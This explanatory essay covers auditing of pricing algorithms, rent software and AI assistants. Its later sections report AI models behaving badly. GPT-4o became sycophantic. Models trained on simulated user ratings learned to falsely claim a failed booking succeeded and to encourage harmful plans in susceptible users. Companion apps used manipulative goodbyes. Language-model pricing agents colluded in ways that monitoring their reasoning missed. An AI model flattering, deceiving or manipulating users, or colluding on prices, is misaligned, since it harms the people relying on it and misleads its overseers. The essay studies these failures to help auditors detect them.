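Fear of cancellations can explain why Allstate would limit increases, but not why it would limit cuts, since few people leave an insurer over a large discount. Allstate might have needed to limit the cuts to make up for the revenue it lost by limiting increases. Even then, the customers it was already overcharging would have paid to keep the others. Allstate called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect, and said it had aimed to minimize disruption and offer competitive prices.

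Maryland rejected Allstate's plan in May 2014 because it did not limit increases equally for customers with similar risks. Allstate says it withdrew the filing, but the state says the company did so only after the denial letter. In 2015 Allstate told Louisiana's regulators that no state had disapproved the model. An auditor who relies on a company's summary of its regulatory history could easily miss a rejection, so it is worth requesting the regulators' letters.

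Regulators elsewhere disagreed about such plans. By early 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, DC, had issued public statements prohibiting price optimization. Florida's regulators objected to basing drivers' premiums on their "modeled reaction to rate changes". But Allstate's filings in at least 10 states mentioned a retention model. Arkansas said its law did not prohibit such a model, because the law banned only discrimination based on race, color, creed or national origin. In California, documents described by The Markup (2022) alleged that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers by $1 billion. The parties agreed to mediation in early 2022.

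Bans also depend on regulators recognizing the practice. When Georgia asked in 2019 whether a proposed plan used price optimization, Allstate said no, partly because the term had no consistent definition. It also argued that the state should approve the algorithm because each variable in it was lawful. Georgia rejected the plan anyway. Checking that each variable is lawful is a procedural test that doesn't show how the algorithm uses them. Louisiana's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, used a better test when he objected that the company wanted to charge people more if they were unlikely to leave, because that objection applies whatever the company calls the practice.

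### Random prices for groceries

A seller can learn how customers respond to prices without knowing anything about them as individuals. In September 2025, Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill identical baskets at the same time on the grocery platform Instacart, using five Safeway and Target stores. According to *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025), 437 people took part and 193 provided usable data.

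About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, DC, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7%, which the researchers calculated as $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure is best read as an upper estimate because it compares a household that always gets an expensive basket with one that always gets a cheap basket. Random assignment makes either unlikely unless shoppers stay in the same group.

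The researchers found no meaningful connection between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or, where they had the data, past use of Instacart. A sample this small could miss modest differences, but the result fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random without using personal or demographic data.

Random assignment is about as fair as a procedure can get, but the retailer still runs the test to learn which price earns more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dozen eggs cost the store $3.50. Out of every 1,000 shoppers, 100 buy them at $3.99 and 90 buy them at $4.79, so the store earns $49 at the lower price and about $116 at the higher one. If the store maximizes margin, it will then charge everyone $4.79. A bias audit would find nothing during the test or afterward.

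Instacart had advertised that its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1–3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2–5%. It also said that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. The company defended the tests by saying they helped retailers learn what mattered to customers and keep essential items affordable. That is possible, since a retailer can also learn from a test that a lower price earns more. An auditor could check by comparing the prices that stores adopted after the tests with those they charged before.

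On 22 December 2025, Instacart ended the price tests. According to Fortune (2025), the company said the tests were neither dynamic pricing, in which prices rise with demand, nor surveillance pricing, which uses personal information. But Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, and it had told Groundwork that brands may use behavioral data to decide on offers. An auditor should count these promotions and discounts as part of the price. The displayed saving also matters. In one test, every shopper saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

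### Laws on personalized prices

American lawmakers have moved quickly to restrict prices based on personal data. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, lists Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey as states that have enacted bans. New Jersey's law was signed on 23 July (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026). It covers groceries and applies to data collected online or through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring in stores (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026).

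| Place | Measure | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Notice that an algorithm used personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland, Connecticut | Bans | Enacted |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries | Signed in July 2026 |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council on 12 November |
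| New York State | Ban | Passed by the legislature in June, unsigned |

New York State's bill would prohibit prices based on data traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location, according to *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026). *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026) reports that, as of 19 November, business groups were urging the governor to veto it.

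A ban on using personal data would probably not stop tests like Instacart's, if they worked as the company described. Exceptions for discounts could also weaken the bans. The insurer in the example could set a list price of £500 for everyone and offer Anna £150 off, so both customers would pay what they paid before. New York City's bill exempts only "bona fide" discounts that are legitimate and transparent, so someone would have to decide whether Anna's discount qualifies.

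New York's existing rule requires a prominent notice saying "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," but companies might not display it clearly. In January 2026 the state's attorney general complained that Instacart's disclosures were on a page that shoppers could reach only by clicking fine print.

Even a prominent notice doesn't disclose the objective. As Groundwork Collaborative points out, the law does not require a company to specify which data it used or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A seller that used personal data to estimate costs could display the same notice as one that used them to find customers who won't leave. If the invented insurer displayed such a notice, Anna and Ben would both see it, but Ben would have no way of knowing that he was paying £150 more.

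More specific information can help. Since 2017, British insurers have had to show last year's premium next to the renewal quote, and the FCA estimated that this saved customers £185 million a year. But 6 million people still paid high prices in 2018. Ben can see from last year's premium how much his price has risen, but he also needs to know what a new customer with the same risk would pay.

Suppose the insurer had to give Ben that figure, and he became much more willing to leave, so that his k fell from 400 to 150. The insurer would still maximise margin times the chance of renewal, but its most profitable price for Ben would fall from £500 to £375.

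## Check prices across the whole market

Telling Ben what a new customer pays helps him only if some insurer will sell to him for less. An auditor who examines one seller at a time can't tell whether all of them charge too much. Pricing programs can raise prices too high across the whole market even when each program seems acceptable by itself.

The *competitive price* is the price sellers reach when each charges whatever earns it the most that round, given what the others charge. If two sellers offer the same item and every buyer takes the cheaper one, this price is roughly the cost of supplying the item, because at any higher price one seller could win the whole market by charging a cent less. The *monopoly price* is what a single seller would charge.

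*Collusion* has a narrower meaning in American law than in economics. Courts now generally require an express agreement between competitors, so firms don't break the law merely by watching each other and keeping prices high. Economists usually look for rewards and punishments, such as a seller that keeps its price high while its rival does and slashes it when the rival doesn't. An auditor can look for an agreement in the sellers' messages and test whether their programs retaliate against a price cut. Two programs can pass both checks and still charge far more than the competitive price.

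### High prices without a threat

In an invented market, sellers A and B supply the same item at no cost to themselves. Each round, one buyer willing to pay up to $10 buys from the cheaper seller. Prices are in whole cents, so the competitive price is a cent or two.

B's program tosses a coin each round and charges $5 or $10. It never looks at A's prices, so it can't threaten or reward A. A's program works out which price earns the most against B:

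| A's price | Chance of a sale | A's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 100% | $4.99 |
| $7.00 | 50% | $3.50 |
| $9.99 | 50% | $4.995 |

A does best at $9.99, though only by half a cent. B can widen that margin by charging $10 slightly more often. If B charged $10 51% of the time, A would earn $5.09 by staying at $9.99.

With the fair coin, A sells at $9.99 in half of the rounds and B sells at $5 in the other half. Buyers pay an average of about $7.50 per round, of which about $5.00 goes to A and $2.50 to B.

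*Regret* is how much more a seller would have earned by always charging the best single price in hindsight. A's regret is zero, so a regret test would clear it. B would have earned $9.98 per round by always charging $9.98, but it earned $2.50. Its regret is therefore $7.48 per round, and the test would flag it.

But B hasn't made a mistake, because its regret is calculated as if A would have stayed at $9.99. A learning program would soon have responded to $9.98 by charging $9.97, and the two would have undercut each other almost to zero. B leaves A half of the sales at a high price, so A has no reason to lower it. B earns $2.50 a round this way, compared with about a cent under competition.

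Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that the problem goes well beyond this example. A may use any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the rival does. B may use any policy that earns at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random. The average price is then at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the steps between prices, and both sellers share in the revenue.

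The proven fractions of monopoly revenue are small. For uniformly random pricing, the proof guarantees B only about 1%, though direct calculation gives more. If B picks prices at random between zero and $10, A's best price is about $5, and buyers pay $3.75 on average.

B can do better still with a carefully chosen mix of prices. Set the monopoly price at 1 and suppose that B charges more than p with probability v/p, for every p between v and 1. A then earns p × v/p = v at any price in that range and has no regret about staying just below 1. B sells whenever its own price is lower, and earns

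v × ln(1/v),

which is largest at v = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller earns 0.37 and buyers pay 2/e, about 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same fraction numerically for up to 200 price levels.

They also show that if A's algorithm meets a stricter regret condition, the two programs can form an equilibrium in which neither seller would gain much by switching to any other program. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view in economics that high prices come from either threats or someone's failure to optimize. The model has only two sellers and assumes that buyers always buy, so the 74% is not a forecast for a real market.

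### How a regret audit works

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose requiring every seller that uses a pricing algorithm to show that its regret is low, meaning that it charges close to the best price it can, given what its rivals do. Hartline and colleagues treat low regret as evidence of *plausible non-collusion*. A seller that fails may simply be bad at setting prices, but they think regulators could fairly hold it to the standard anyway, because algorithms that meet it already exist.

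The audit uses *calibrated regret*, which is stricter than the ordinary kind. It takes each price the seller used and asks whether some other price would have earned more on those same occasions:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another.

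An example from the paper shows why ordinary regret is too weak. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but Seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. She charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as Seller 2. Her average profit is about 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 she could make with the best single price, so she has no ordinary regret. She does have calibrated regret, because she would have made about 0.191 per buyer if she had charged 0.60 whenever she charged 0.66.

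To estimate it, the auditor needs the seller's own records but not the source code:

1. In each round, the seller's program records the probability it gave each price, the price it drew and how much it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what the other prices would have earned. If the program charges $8 in only 2% of rounds, each sale at $8 counts fifty times, to stand in for the rounds in which the program charged something else.
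3. The auditor picks a plausible range for the seller's costs, calculates calibrated regret at each cost and keeps the lowest figure.
4. The seller passes if the figure is below a threshold. The test needs enough rounds to separate sellers below the threshold from those at twice the threshold or more with high confidence.

The second step originally required the program to try every possible price occasionally, including prices the seller would never want to charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed that requirement. For a price the seller never tried, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, and the seller passes if even that figure is low.

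The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for calibrated regret. It constructs a market where two sellers have no private information and vanishing ordinary regret, yet both charge more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds.

The audit's main weakness is that it relies on the auditor's estimate of the sellers' costs. Suppose A and B both charged $6 for an item that cost them nothing and split the sales. Each would earn $3.00 a round but could earn $5.99 by charging a cent less, so each has a regret of $2.99. If the auditor accepted that the item might cost $5.98, undercutting would seem to gain them nothing and both would pass. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where sellers with high prices failed when the auditor's cost range was narrow and accurate but passed when it extended far above their true costs. An auditor therefore needs invoices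 or industry cost data as well as the pricing records.

The coin-tossing seller, B, by contrast, has a regret of at least $2.49 per round whatever cost the auditor assumes, because it keeps selling at $5 when it could either charge $9.98 or not sell at all.

If both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, prices in the two-seller market converge to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this also happens when both sellers use *mean-based* no-regret algorithms, a common type that rarely picks a price that would have done clearly worse than another against the rival's past prices. Their bound on the number of rounds this takes grows as k^(3k), where k is the number of price levels. With 20 levels that is about 10^78, which is too large to be a useful estimate of how long convergence takes.

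Both results require every seller to meet the condition. A certificate for A would be accurate, but buyers would still pay $7.50, so an auditor has to test B as well to draw any conclusion about the market price.

### Learning programs and language models

The worry about pricing programs comes largely from simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which a program keeps updating its estimate of what each action earns and increasingly picks the best. The programs' only instruction was to maximize their own profit. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level by responding to a price cut with one of their own and then slowly raising prices again.

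Other researchers disputed how general this was. Den Boer and colleagues examined the same algorithm in 2022 and concluded that the simulations did not show it systematically learning to collude. Abada and Lambin found that programs could end up at high prices because they had explored too few alternatives. Whether high prices come from collusion or too little exploration matters to a court looking for punishment schemes, but buyers pay the same either way. Hartline and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory that prices in two-station German gasoline markets rose substantially after both stations switched to algorithmic pricing.

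Sellers can now have a language model set their prices, and the model's goal depends partly on how its prompt is worded. In 2024 Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents could reach high prices without any instruction to collude, and that the prompt affected how high. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reproduced the effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, although prices were further from the monopoly level than in the original. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive benchmark. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to that benchmark. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect and pushed prices below the benchmark for that market.

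A prompt worked much better in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Pairs of similar agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices above the competitive level, by 22% with DeepSeek-R1. This effect was weaker when the agents differed, though a difference in model size alone mattered little. When the researchers told these agents not to collude, prices fell to about $1.04, close to cost and 29% below the competitive benchmark.

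That is good for buyers, but the agents were no longer maximizing profit, so a seller would have a reason to remove the instruction. A regret test using the sellers' true costs would probably flag these agents too, for charging too little. The two experiments used different models and wording, so an auditor has enough reason to test the exact prompt and model that a seller uses, against the rivals it actually faces. Reading the agents' explanations is no substitute for this testing. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and concluded that monitoring their stated reasoning cannot by itself guard against collusion.

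### RealPage and the price of rent

The best-known dispute over pricing software involves one program that many competitors used. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued the company in August 2024, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government also objected that the software could recommend rents above a price ceiling but not below a price floor, both of which RealPage calculated from competitors' data. The complaint alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents.

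RealPage denied wrongdoing. In Rental Housing Journal's *RealPage Agrees to Proposed Justice Department Settlement Over Rent Price-Fixing*, the company argues that the confidential rents were typically lower than advertised ones, so using them led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. This is plausible for the data alone, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the floor and ceiling. An auditor with access to the software could check the claim about the data by rerunning old recommendations with and without the competitors' figures.

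The company settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. Its main terms restrict data and design:

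| Term | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Rent recommendations may not use competitors' nonpublic data, with limited exceptions | Data |
| Nonpublic training data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Data |
| Existing models may not use locations narrower than a state | Data |
| Each landlord decides when the software may accept recommendations automatically | Design |
| Rents may go below the floor by the same percentage as they may go above the ceiling | Design |
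| RealPage may not artificially lower the number of units it aims to lease | Design |

Under these terms, RealPage can still recommend whatever rent it calculates will earn a landlord the most. The rule on the number of units comes closest to changing that objective, because it stops the software from holding apartments back to support a higher rent.

The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favors stronger enforcement, criticized the deal in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). It pointed out that competitors can coordinate by following the same pricing rule even if they share no data. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, and each could safely raise rents by 10%, expecting the others to do something similar. A $1,500 apartment would then cost $1,650.

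This would work only if landlords didn't undercut one another. Suppose one of them fills 88 of 100 apartments at $1,650 and could fill all 100 at $1,500. It collects $145,200 a month but could collect $150,000, so its regret is at least $4,800 a month, before any extra costs of filling the other 12. A regret audit could therefore reveal a landlord following the recommendation against its own immediate interest. The auditor would need a good estimate of how many apartments the landlord could fill at the lower rent, because the regret would disappear if it could fill only 96.

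The Institute also argued that the data limits still let a landlord collect confidential figures from competitors and type them into the software. But the Justice Department says that recommendations will rely only on a landlord's own nonpublic data and on public data. The department told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026).

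Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that the court had approved settlements of nearly $360 million. They cover people who rented directly from landlords at properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The landlords agreed not to give RealPage nonpublic data for setting competitors' rents, another restriction on data. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents.

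Some claims remain open. In July 2026 a Tennessee judge let the attorneys general of four states and Washington, DC, seek fines and court orders but not damages for residents, because the renters' settlements had already dealt with those, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In North Carolina, RealPage argues that its federal settlement leaves the states suing there with nothing to pursue, which the states dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that the federal government has been settling with the landlords one by one and proposed a judgment for the property manager Pinnacle in September.

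The government has five years to ask for further relief if the RealPage judgment fails to fix the problem. The American Antitrust Institute wants the government to keep watching rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stay above the competitive level. RealPage must pay for a compliance monitor, whose listed duties include checking the company's use of data, its software's features and its discussions with landlords, but not what tenants pay.

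## Check what an AI assistant or feed is rewarded for

Many AI assistants and most social media feeds cost nothing to use, so an auditor can't look for an overcharge. The harm to users takes other forms, such as acting on flattering advice or losing an evening to scrolling. The company gains users' approval, their time or advertising revenue, and the system can end up maximizing any of these. An auditor therefore checks whether they influenced the model's training or the company's decisions about what to release.

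### How approval gets into a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, usually in these steps:

1. The developer trains the model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models.
2. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Their choices are the *preference data*.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time.
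4. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model and other signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. The *reward function* is the full scoring rule, including the weight of each signal.
5. The company runs an *A/B test*, a live experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.
6. Managers compare the two on a launch metric, such as user ratings or time spent, and decide whether to release the new version.

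User approval can enter at several of these steps. Raters may prefer agreeable replies in step 2, and thumbs-up ratings can supply a signal in step 4 and the launch metric in step 6. A company that trains and tests a model on thumbs-up ratings has little independent evidence that the model is better, because it trained the model to get them.

A feed's builders, like an AI assistant's, have to pick a score and weights. Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected viewing time. A video that holds half its viewers for 60 seconds and loses the rest immediately scores 30 seconds, so it ranks above a post that everyone reads with interest for 20 seconds.

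### Two answers to one question

Someone might show an assistant a plan for a café and ask whether to quit their job to open it. An accurate reply, explaining that the rent would exceed the likely profit, might score 0.90 for correctness and 0.50 for approval. A flattering reply that praises the plan and mentions the rent only in passing might score 0.60 for correctness and 0.95 for approval.

| | Correctness | Approval | Reward with equal weights | Reward with 70% on correctness |
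|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reply | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.705 |

With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes replies like it more common. If correctness has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, the accurate reply scores 0.50 + 0.40w and the flattering one scores 0.95 − 0.35w. The scores are equal at w = 0.6, so the accurate reply scores higher only if correctness has more than 60% of the weight.

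A developer can cross that line without deciding to care less about correctness. Suppose the reward gives 70 points to correctness and 30 to approval, and the team adds a thumbs-up signal worth another 30. If the new signal also measures approval, correctness falls from 70% of the total to 70/130, or 54%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. The flattering reply now scores higher, 0.76 to 0.72.

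Common tests could easily miss this change. The model could pass a toxicity test because its flattering reply is polite, and a bias test, which compares how it treats different groups, because it flatters everyone. It could also pass a test of factual recall, such as a question about how cafés calculate their profit, because the user isn't hoping for a particular answer. All three tests can be accurate, but none measures whether the model gives worse advice when the truth is unwelcome. An auditor could test for this by asking about the same café twice, once as the user's own dream and once as a stranger's plan, and comparing the replies.

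### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, withdrew an update that had this problem. It had released the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

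By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

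That explanation matches the arithmetic of the café example, but it was the company's own early assessment. The new signal probably contributed, but we can't tell how much, because neither account gives the signals' weights or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. OpenAI had a reasonable case for trying the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

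The review before launch had produced mixed evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

The experts had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching bad advice given to someone asking in good faith.

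The managers weighed the experts' doubts against the favorable numbers and launched because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. An auditor who matched each requirement in the spec to a launch test, as with the claims on a slot machine certificate, would have found no test for sycophancy.

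OpenAI then made or promised changes to both the objective and the checks before launch. It said it would revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction had heavy weight in the objective. Sycophancy tests would become part of the launch process, and problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a release even if the A/B test looked good. Some users would be able to try new versions early, and hands-on testing would count for more.

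The new checks address the failure directly. The new target is also better, but it is still a proxy, because someone can stay fond of an assistant whose advice cost them money. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI had a good aim and chose a poor proxy for it, since it withdrew the update within days of release even though test users liked it. A company that kept such a model because it raised usage would be harder to defend.

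### What models learned from simulated users

Researchers had warned about this kind of training five months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in most of the settings.

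In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the assistant a bad rating when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

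Not all real users would reward that, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not say outright that the user was gullible.

This kind of targeting is difficult to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 random conversations would expect to see two with such users and has a 13% chance of seeing none. Standard benchmarks can also miss it. Training often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged even when every simulated user was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the differences from the original model disappeared. An auditor should therefore write test cases in which users show signs of dependence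 or poor judgment, and report those results separately from the average.

The attempted fixes could make matters worse. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the assistant began discouraging users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

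The main weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users had a good experience after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They reply that only a small minority of users has to behave like the simulated ones. That is plausible, but their experiments can't establish it. They also point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that used real people and found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

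The GPT-4o update later provided some evidence from a deployed product that ratings from real users can push a large model toward agreement. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory deserves an auditor's attention because a model with memory has more information for telling users apart.

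### Companions that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers classified each reply, counting it as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

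| App | Carried ads | Sold premium add-ons | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 118 |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 114 |
| Replika | No | Yes | 62 |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 53 |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 27 |
| Flourish | No | No | 0 |

The first five apps produced 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000, or 37%. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers had predicted it would behave differently.

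The pattern fits their explanation that apps try to keep users because engagement brings in money. But Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five, so an auditor can't infer an app's behavior from its business model. An auditor also can't tell from the replies what caused them. A company may have trained its model to keep users, or the model may have been imitating clingy characters from fiction. The company's reward function and launch metrics would help to settle this.

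To see whether such replies work, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye, got one of six replies, and could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was slightly different in this experiment.

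| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

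The paper's headline claim is that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. That is roughly the increase in messages for the best-performing reply, and the neutral group sent almost none. Time rose about sixfold, by 82 seconds, an increase that matters more for a product people open every day than for one they use once.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. A follow-up with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

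The hint is also the tactic that market pressure is least likely to discourage. It kept people longest, yet it made readers no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral goodbye did. A company that tested all six replies for engagement and complaints would probably choose it. An auditor should therefore test for the hint specifically instead of waiting for users to object.

These experiments show that the wording of one reply can delay a user's exit. They involved paid participants and a single conversation, so they don't show that companion apps cause lasting overuse or loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and any audit of the companions' effects would have to count that benefit.

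### Ads next to the answer

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would not influence answers, advertisers would not see conversations and users could turn off personalization. The ads would be clearly labeled and appear below the answer, but not near topics such as health, mental health or politics. The company also said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It argued that ads would let more people use the product with fewer limits or without paying.

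The business grew quickly, and by 31 August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers for late August, and 83 countries to OpenAI's 89.

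An auditor can partly check the promise about answers by looking at how the system chooses ads. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an ad system that turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, then looks for matching ads. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and picks out candidate ads. The system then runs auctions, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). All of this happens separately from the system that writes the reply.

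If this description is accurate, an advertiser can't pay to change a particular answer, but advertising can still influence which model the company releases. Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of an assistant, neither of which is ever shown an ad. Version A answers the question and stops. Version B often adds a suggestion about something to buy, so the ad system finds a suitable ad in 30 out of 100 conversations instead of 20. If managers choose the version that earns more, they will release B, even though the ads are still separate from the answers.

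To rule this out, an auditor needs the list of reward signals and the figures that managers see before a launch. Ad revenue, ad clicks and time spent should not be among the reasons for choosing a model. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it looked at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests. This is consistent with its later statement about time spent, because a company can measure something without trying to increase it. But the auditor should ask which patterns OpenAI measures and whether a fall in usage has ever stopped a launch.

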